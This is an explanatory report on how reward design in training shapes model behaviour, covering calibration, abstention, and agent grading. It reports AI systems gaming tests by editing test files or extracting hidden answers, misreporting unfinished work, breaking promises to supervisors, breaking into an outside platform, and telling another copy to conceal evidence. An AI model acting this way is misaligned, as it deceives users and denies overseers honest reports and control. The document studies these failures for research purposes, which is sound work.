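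Another approach is to have a model help the annotator. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the annotator. Committee accuracy was 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's partial answers, close to the 62.5% without help.

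Those averages don't separate the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong. With help, committees did better on the first group and much worse on the second. Their accuracy on Sonnet's errors was 20.6% with Sonnet's help and 36.7% without. On Gemini's errors it was 21.8% with Gemini's help and 36.2% without. Annotators who correct fewer of the AI's mistakes are less useful for training it, even if their overall accuracy goes up.

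These comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the help caused the difference. Each kind of help also came from only one model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The pattern is still plausible, because when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, people who picked from the list rarely found the right one. On a set of questions about lying, they found it 11% of the time.

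This seems to conflict with the Skywork result, in which AI tools made annotators' labels much more useful. One likely reason is that the two groups got different kinds of help. Skywork's annotators had to look up facts and had code run for them, which gave them evidence to judge by. Shi and colleagues' raters mostly received a model's answers, and the assisting models had no access to search. On a set of factual questions, committees were 26.3 points less accurate with Sonnet's suggestions than without. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw search results and evidence but no verdict. If that holds up, developers can get more out of annotators' judgement by giving them better ways to check responses, but not by showing them a model's verdict.

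### The undisclosed mix

How much annotators limit a current chatbot's quality depends on how its developer divides the work between people and AI. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A developer that gets nearly all its comparisons from AI judges could lose most of its annotators and hardly notice for months, but a shortage of the right specialists could badly delay one that uses people for the cases its AI judges get wrong.

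Developers pay some experts hundreds of dollars an hour, which suggests that good judgement on hard questions is scarcer than simple labels. Pay is only indirect evidence of this, because some of those experts may be writing difficult maths problems with checkable answers rather than comparing replies. Lambert's book also describes a growing use of rubrics, in which a model scores answers against written criteria. People can contribute by deciding those criteria, without comparing replies themselves.

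Anyone who claims that annotators limit a leading chatbot's quality should therefore be able to say which kind of answer is affected and what is in short supply. For example, a company may have enough opinions about tone but too few oncologists to check medical answers. Its staff could test whether it needs more labels or better ones by retraining one model with half of its human comparisons removed, and again with the same comparisons relabelled under something like the Skywork protocol. If removing comparisons makes little difference and relabelling them makes a large one, hiring more annotators to work in the same way would waste money.

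## Why rewarding correct answers can teach a model to guess

Verifiable rewards replace the annotator's judgement with an automatic check. On a maths problem, the model puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, and usually earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Annotators' preference for confident answers no longer affects the reward, but this check still encourages unjustified confidence because it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

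### What the check doesn't measure

The program compares only final answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets the full reward a quarter of the time. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounded. And if every training problem has a solution, the model gets no practice at recognising problems that have none.

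A popular algorithm for this training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with two right answers, three wrong ones and three admissions that it doesn't know. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and all other responses earn 0, the average is 0.25. The wrong answers and the admissions both fall 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average drops to −0.125, and the admissions, still at 0, are slightly above it.

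### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect an average score of

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

from answering. This beats the zero for abstaining when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). For a model that is 30% sure, the rule works out as follows:

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering when 30% sure | Better choice |
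|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | Abstain |

With no penalty, a model scores highest on 100 such questions by answering them all, and about 70 of its answers will be wrong. With either penalty, it scores highest by answering none, which avoids those errors but also gives up about 30 right answers.

A model's incentive to guess depends on the gap between its scores for a wrong answer and an abstention. Some developers score wrong answers −1, but if "I don't know" also gets −1 because it doesn't match the reference, guessing has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, write that such rewards produce "good test-takers" rather than "honest communicators".

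Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the benchmarks that developers compete on. They examined ten popular ones, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

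They attribute some of these errors to pretraining rather than grading. Arbitrary facts like birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on these questions, but it would then score lower on most leaderboards.

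They propose stating a confidence target t in the question itself and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A 75% target implies a penalty of 3 (the paper's text misprints this as 2), and a 90% target a penalty of 9. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this, since one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect alongside all the others.

Kalai and colleagues' mathematics is hard to dispute, but they didn't train models under different grading rules and compare them, so it is less certain how much benchmark grading has shaped real chatbots.

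### The hallucination tax

For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

The team then tested the models on problems with no answer. It made some of these by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit solvable problems, often by deleting a necessary fact. In one, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, but o3-mini had removed the information about where the list starts. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

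All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of human-written unanswerable maths problems before training and 8% after. It was already answering most of them, so the training made an existing tendency worse.

Next, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now refused 85% of the human-written problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although its training had covered only maths. Its accuracy on school maths was 85%, compared with 90% after standard training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mix.

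This version still had no penalty for wrong answers, so changing the questions was enough to restore most refusals. But the 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the team didn't test the models on factual questions that have answers. A model that had stopped answering factual questions altogether would also have scored well.

A later experiment did count unnecessary refusals and found a larger drawback. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without unanswerable questions. Without them, it got 67.5% of answerable questions right but refused only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. With them, it refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones was 57.2% and it wrongly refused a fifth of them. Without the penalty for wrongful refusals, that share rose to 36.2%. The model also earned a higher reward for identifying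 the missing information, which it did for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions.

### Confidence before and after training

Rewarding right answers can also distort the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Suppose a model correctly gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B a 40% chance. It will be right 52% of the time if it chooses at random in those proportions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 60% of the time if it always chooses A. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

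The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI fine-tuned with RLHF, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the company's plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimisation. This suggests that preference training caused most of the loss of calibration.

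Developers can repair much of this miscalibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained by direct preference optimisation had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and further fine-tuning cut this to about 2 points. Training for calibration alone brought the gap close to zero, but the model then guessed almost at random, with suitably low confidence, and was right only 25% of the time.

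In 2025 attention moved to reasoning models, which get much more training with verifiable rewards. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for two of these models, o3 and o4-mini, as evidence that reasoning models hallucinated more than others. Newer models have long since replaced both of them and GPT-4.

### How often current models guess

The research firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models guess by asking them 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects including law, health and software. In this test, called AA-Omniscience, the models can't search the web. The firm tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

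Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, and it is easy to misread. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

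wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out fully right answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. At that rate, a model that gets 60% of all questions right gets about 24% wrong, and one that gets 30% right gets about 41% wrong.

Results from 2025 show why the hallucination rate should be reported alongside accuracy. The last column and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are derived from the other scores that Jackson and colleagues published.

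| Model (2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave noticeably more wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the four models but also the fewest correct answers, and a model that abstained on every question would have a wrong-answer rate of zero.

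The 2026 gap between 59% and 4% can't be attributed solely to how each company trains its models, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data and knowledge. Each rate covers a different set of questions, the ones that particular model couldn't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort. The rate also partly reflects how well a model follows the instruction to abstain. Still, the low Gemini rates show that a leading developer can build a model that rarely guesses on this test.

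### What a penalty for errors costs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, isolated the effect of the reward by training the same model on the same questions and changing only how the answers were scored. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions using Wikipedia passages. The first reward in the table gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The next deducted a point for a wrong answer. The team's own reward, CalibraRL, deducted more for errors made with high confidence, and gave more for abstaining when most of the model's other attempts at the question were wrong. The percentages are calculated from the paper's scores on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

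| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| One point off for errors | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

The simple penalty reduced wrong answers by 31 percentage points and right answers by 16. CalibraRL reduced both by about another 7 points, so it is an improvement only for users who mind an error more than a missing answer. Compared with rewarding right answers only, CalibraRL reduced right answers slightly more than wrong ones on TriviaQA, an easier question set.

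The same algorithm and data produced either a model that always guessed or one that abstained on most questions, depending on the reward. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make models guess.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, keeping the penalty for errors at one point and varying the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns r, answering scores higher on average when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5, that threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Neither of the two models they tested ever abstained at this setting.

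At r = 0.3, the threshold is 65%. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, got 48% of the questions right and 10% wrong, and abstained on 41%. At r = −0.5, it got 61% right and 39% wrong. The 2-billion-parameter model abstained on every question at r = 0.3, although it had originally answered nearly half of them correctly. Small differences mean little because the test set had only about 100 questions, but the differences here are large.

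The method can also fail to teach a model to abstain. On open-ended maths problems, the smaller model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the algorithm had hardly any abstentions to reward. Reinforcement learning alone left the model's abstention rate at zero.

### When a model stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a penalty can stop a model from answering even questions it can get right. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 10% chance on the rest, and loses 3 points for each error. Answering only the easy half would give the best average score, 0.4. Answering everything would give −0.9, and answering nothing would give 0.

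Training can raise the model's average reward from −0.9 to 0 and leave it there. The quickest way for the model to stop losing points is to answer less often, on easy questions as well as hard ones. Once it almost never answers, it produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce. The KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, also has almost no effect by then. Because the average reward has risen, a developer watching only that curve would think training was going well.

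The team reproduced this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a mix of easy and hard questions chosen to meet the conditions of its theory. On 500 separate questions that the model was good at, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run where the hard questions contributed nothing to the reward signal, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter version also stopped answering within ten steps, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

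Zhang and colleagues, among others, have used penalties without this happening. Che and colleagues attribute earlier successes partly to training questions easy enough that answering gave a net reward on average. Their own experiments covered only one family of models and required the models to choose at the first token whether to answer or refuse.

### Asking for confidence instead

One solution is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. The developer decides afterwards how much confidence an answer needs before a user sees it. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, this approach let through 98% of answers, and 94% were right.

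Training needs a reward that is highest, on average, when a model states its actual chance of being right. Wu and colleagues use 2pc − p², where p is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.6p − p² on average, which is highest at p = 0.3, so stating a higher or lower confidence reduces its average reward. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on maths, was about as well calibrated on factual questions as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer of them correctly.

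Wu and colleagues also tried putting the confidence target in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but their model behaved much the same whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn that the penalties differ.

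He and colleagues removed that division and limited the influence of the largest penalties on training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required it to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training with verifiable rewards. A model can therefore learn to abstain on request while keeping nearly all its ability to answer.

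This worked much better for maths than for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual questions, a 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the accuracy target by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as after ordinary training. It answered fewer of those questions, but the answers it did give were hardly more trustworthy.

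## Agent training: automatic checks, graders and misreported work

A maths problem has a single final answer to check, whereas a coding agent may work for hours, change dozens of files and then write a summary of what it did. The reward for all of this is still usually one score at the end.

### One training task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI. Some worked at AI developers and others at start-ups that sell training tasks. Barber and Denain describe a typical coding task as starting with an environment, which is a package containing an operating system, some tools and a version of a program's code with a particular bug. The agent gets a prompt to fix the bug. The grader is a set of tests. Some fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed, and others already pass and should keep passing.

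The agent reads files, edits them and runs the program. When it stops, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.

The model attempts the same task many times, perhaps 64, and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces the attempts that pass. In its basic form, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If an attempt fixes a bug, for example, training reinforces the edit that fixed it, but also any unnecessary steps and the closing summary, even if the summary is inaccurate.

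A task is useless for this kind of training if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task for harder ones.

Other environments imitate websites and office software. In a copy of Airbnb, the agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. In a copy of Excel, it might build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

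### The people behind the grader

Experts write the task and often a reference solution. For work that no program can check, they also write a rubric, which a language model uses to score each attempt. An accountant's rubric for a revenue report might require the right totals and a warning that one month's records are missing. If the accountant forgets to include the warning in the rubric, a report without the warning scores as well as one with it.

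One founder told Barber and Denain that, for people who write tasks, knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more than knowledge of machine learning. When no attempt succeeds, a second expert may try the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible. The suppliers have the same trouble with contractors as they do with preference data. A researcher asked how a buyer can make sure that they're "not just using LLMs", and a founder said that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Mercor, Surge and Handshake now sell environments as well as annotation.

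| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that gave the website price, counts more than 35 companies selling environments. It reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites, which would cost several million dollars. By September 2025, according to a news report that Barber and Denain cite, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion.

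*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, calculates the cost of training on one. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize has an interest in concluding that buying cheap tasks wastes money, but its figures also show how far one expert's mistake can spread. A faulty test would score all 320 attempts at its task and reward the same fault every time, whereas a wrong label in preference data affects one pair of answers among many thousands.

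### What the reward leaves out

Tests for a small bug fix may cover nearly everything the user wants. For a larger job, such as moving a company's reporting to a new system, the user also wants the code to be easy to maintain, the old data to be preserved and the summary to mention anything left undone. Each needs its own check, and some are hard to check. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same unit tests, but that some make better engineering trade-offs than others. SemiAnalysis reports that people in the field call defining a reward for broader tasks a "dark art".

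If the reward depends only on passing tests, a model can earn it by writing a program that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs, or by changing the tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, rewarded two open models for passing unit tests on coding tasks, regardless of how they did it, and both learned to edit the test files. Buyers of training environments try to prevent this, and the people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of an environment's quality. One mentioned agents that looked up the solution, or found it in later versions of the code that the task's author had left in the environment.

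Training can reward stopping early in a similar way. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, and in some training set-ups an attempt that exceeds the limit fails. The developer may also deduct points for length. If the last part of a job is hard and the grader rarely checks it, skipping it saves effort and avoids a visible failure.

A grader that only runs tests doesn't score the agent's summary of its work, so it rewards neither overstatement nor honesty. The incentive to overstate appears when a person or a language model reads the summary and takes it into account in the grade.

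### A grader that misses one fault in ten

Suppose a language model grades both an agent's work and the agent's report on it. The grader passes all sound work and fails any attempt in which the agent reports a fault. When the work is faulty but the agent reports success, the grader catches the fault 90% of the time.

When an agent can't do a task, an honest report of failure earns 0. A false claim of success earns 0.1 on average, because the grader misses one in ten. Over ten honest attempts and ten dishonest ones, the average reward is about 0.05. Every honest attempt falls below that average, while the dishonest ones average above it, so training makes honest reports rarer even though the grader catches most false claims.

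The harder the task, the more of the reward goes to faulty work. The table assumes that the agent claims success every time.

| Attempts with sound work | Attempts that pass | Share of passes with faulty work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 28% | 29% |
| 2% | 11.8% | 83% |

An impossible task would have a pass rate of 10%, which looks ideal to a buyer who wants hard tasks that the model sometimes solves. Having a second expert attempt the task would expose the problem.

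A modest penalty can reverse the incentive. If the grader deducts λ points whenever it catches a false claim of success, the claim earns 0.1 − 0.9λ points on average, which is negative once λ exceeds about 0.11. If the grader misses half of all faults, the penalty must be more than 1 point. But the grader would also penalize an agent that wrongly believes its work is sound. If the penalty is too large, the agent may learn to report failure on tasks it could have done, much as the question-answering models learned to stop answering.

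### How often models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the evaluation group METR in June 2025, reports high rates of cheating, or reward hacking, in OpenAI's o3. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 reward-hacked in every run. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another of METR's task sets. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that it ran the agents with different software on the two sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

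A year later, cheating made it almost impossible to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

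| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Even the first has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Developers face the same problem in training, because a grader fooled by cheating would count these attempts as successes, and training would then reinforce them.

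In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", R&D World reports. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Anthropic tests for reward hacking with tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must come from cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, cites a reward hacking rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview on these tasks when the instructions clearly forbade it. Earlier Claude models had similar rates, although Greenblatt assumes Anthropic was trying to lower them.

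These results don't show an industry-wide trend. Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, but GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record some months later. The tests differ in difficulty and instructions, and METR warns that task wording and the agent software's prompts can change how much cheating it sees. Developers also keep giving models harder tasks, so a model that cheats less on an old test may cheat just as often on the work people now give it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests.

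A low rate of visible cheating can also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model with much less visible misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection. Apollo Research, which also tests models for safety, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it.

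In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What models believe about their graders

A model that edits test files may have learned only to do that, or it may have a general tendency to do whatever it believes a grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish this tendency from good behaviour, because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how its behaviour changed.

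The team had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers describing two versions of a made-up situation. In one version, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and in the other version this is reversed. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on each version, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The more the copies' choices matched what the grader rewarded, the more "reward-seeking" the team judged the model to be.

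If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. If the team had stated the preferences in the prompt instead, a capable model might have recognised a test and picked the answer that would look good.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that made o3 more capable, before any safety training. During the run, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The balance changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the team's four main coding tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

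Højmark and colleagues then tested a more important choice than which quotation marks to use. The agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing tasks and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
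|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. This suggests that the model already acted as if finishing was what counted. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, even though these documents also said that OpenAI's leaders preferred finishing. A second test, in which the agent could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

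In the paper's tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Some of those actions must have come without written reasoning about a grader, so a developer who reads only the reasoning will miss them. Højmark and colleagues also describe similar findings from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward in training.

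This is some of the best public evidence that continued reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, because it follows the same model through training. But it covers only one run, on a model from 2025, and mostly short programming tasks. The tested checkpoints also lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. The team had to revise its documents extensively before the method gave reliable results, so finding no reward-seeking in another model could just mean the documents hadn't worked.

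The size of the effect also depends on the model. The team took the two models that Redwood had trained to pass unit tests and looked at which of two ways they chose to write a loop in Python. The grader's influence on that choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

### Work that is hard to check

Some misbehaviour is harder to measure than cheating on a hidden test, which is at least easy to define. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped before a job was done, especially on large tasks with vague requirements.

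In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described the work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it hadn't.

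In a similar case, a set-up script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the new machines were ready. In another, each question in a dataset included part of its answer. The model presented a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it as soon as Greenblatt asked about problems. In all of these cases, the model answered honestly when asked directly, so the user mainly needed to know to ask.

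Greenblatt tried several remedies. One required the model to complete a checklist and output a sentence confirming it had done so before it could stop, but the model sometimes output the sentence without finishing the checklist. Another used a second copy of the model as a reviewer. The reviewer caught many of the problems, though a persuasive write-up could mislead it, and it did better when told what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt estimated that these measures solved about 80% of one problem and about half of another. They also slowed the work.

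Greenblatt favours poor grading in training as the explanation. When work is hard to check, a grader may reward a model for skipping the difficult part without saying so, and the habit then carries over to real use. The post calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and describes it as a set of learned habits rather than a deliberate plan to deceive. The mechanism is the same as in the example of the grader that misses one fault in ten. This explanation also fits the models' behaviour, since they tended to skip parts that were hard to do and hard to test.

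But Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's training and describes the explanation as a guess. He also acknowledges that some of the failures could be due to lack of ability. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because it could handle five times as much text at once, not because the underlying habit had gone. Opus 4.6 also cheated more, though Greenblatt had started giving it harder tasks at about the same time.

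The observations come mainly from one researcher's use of two models, along with other people's impressions. Greenblatt often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects these problems to be less common in ordinary programming with a person watching. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time, but the post includes no systematic count. Anthropic had reported more favourable results from its own tests, describing Opus 4.5 in its system card as "broadly well-aligned", with low rates of undesirable behaviour. Both accounts could be accurate if the company mostly tested easier or more typical work.

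### Replies and later models

The most detailed reply came from an employee of an AI lab who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned". The employee accepted the post's observations and, after reading it, thought such behaviour was more common than they had previously believed. But they argued that the post should also have said that current models don't scheme against their developers or pursue harmful goals across many situations, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but was less sure that models never try to cover up their mistakes.

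Another commenter pointed to a counterexample in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The card covers versions of the model from several points in its development, so the released version may not behave this way.

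Several users described similar experiences with Claude. One wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then said, almost always without having checked, that the failing test had already been failing. The head of a company that scans software for security flaws described a seemingly opposite fault, in which the AI found nothing wrong but reported trivial non-problems instead of handing in an empty report. Both habits could come from training that rewards the appearance of useful work. The replies don't show how common either habit is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to comment on a post like this.

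One commenter's reply offers a little support for the grading explanation. At least a month before the post, a company that builds environments for Anthropic had told the commenter about new rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. Opus 4.7 came out within days of the post, and the commenter found it better, particularly at finishing the whole job. Anthropic also said the model had improved. Better tasks may be the reason, but a new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

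In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This is a comparison with Anthropic's other models, so it doesn't show that the older problems have gone. Testing that would require giving successive models equally demanding tasks and comparing each final report with what the agent actually did.

Another commenter suggested that developers could grade some hard-to-check work by its eventual outcome, such as whether a forecast came true or a business plan had visibly failed after six months. A confident summary would then be less likely to earn a high grade, but the reward would arrive months after the attempt. Waiting wouldn't help much with work on which experts still disagree years later.

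Greenblatt expected some improvement and gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time. Greenblatt was more confident that similar behaviour would persist on work where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

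## Whether heavy reinforcement learning trades reliability for competitive gains

Developers know that their models sometimes cheat on tests and oversell their work, and they keep using the kind of training that may encourage it. Some critics blame competition. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers compete for customers, investors and places on leaderboards, and they win these with improvements that people notice.
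2. Reinforcement learning delivers such improvements.
3. Its rewards measure reliability badly or not at all.
4. The harder a developer optimises for those rewards, the further a model's apparent quality runs ahead of its reliability.
5. Developers accept this loss because holding back would cost them more.

Direct evidence shows that reinforcement learning visibly improves models, as in InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version. It also shows that many rewards leave out reliability. For example, a grader that only runs tests doesn't assess the agent's summary. Several experiments support the fourth premise in particular set-ups, but in others, changing the reward reversed the effect. The evidence for the first and last premises, which concern companies' motives, is mostly circumstantial.

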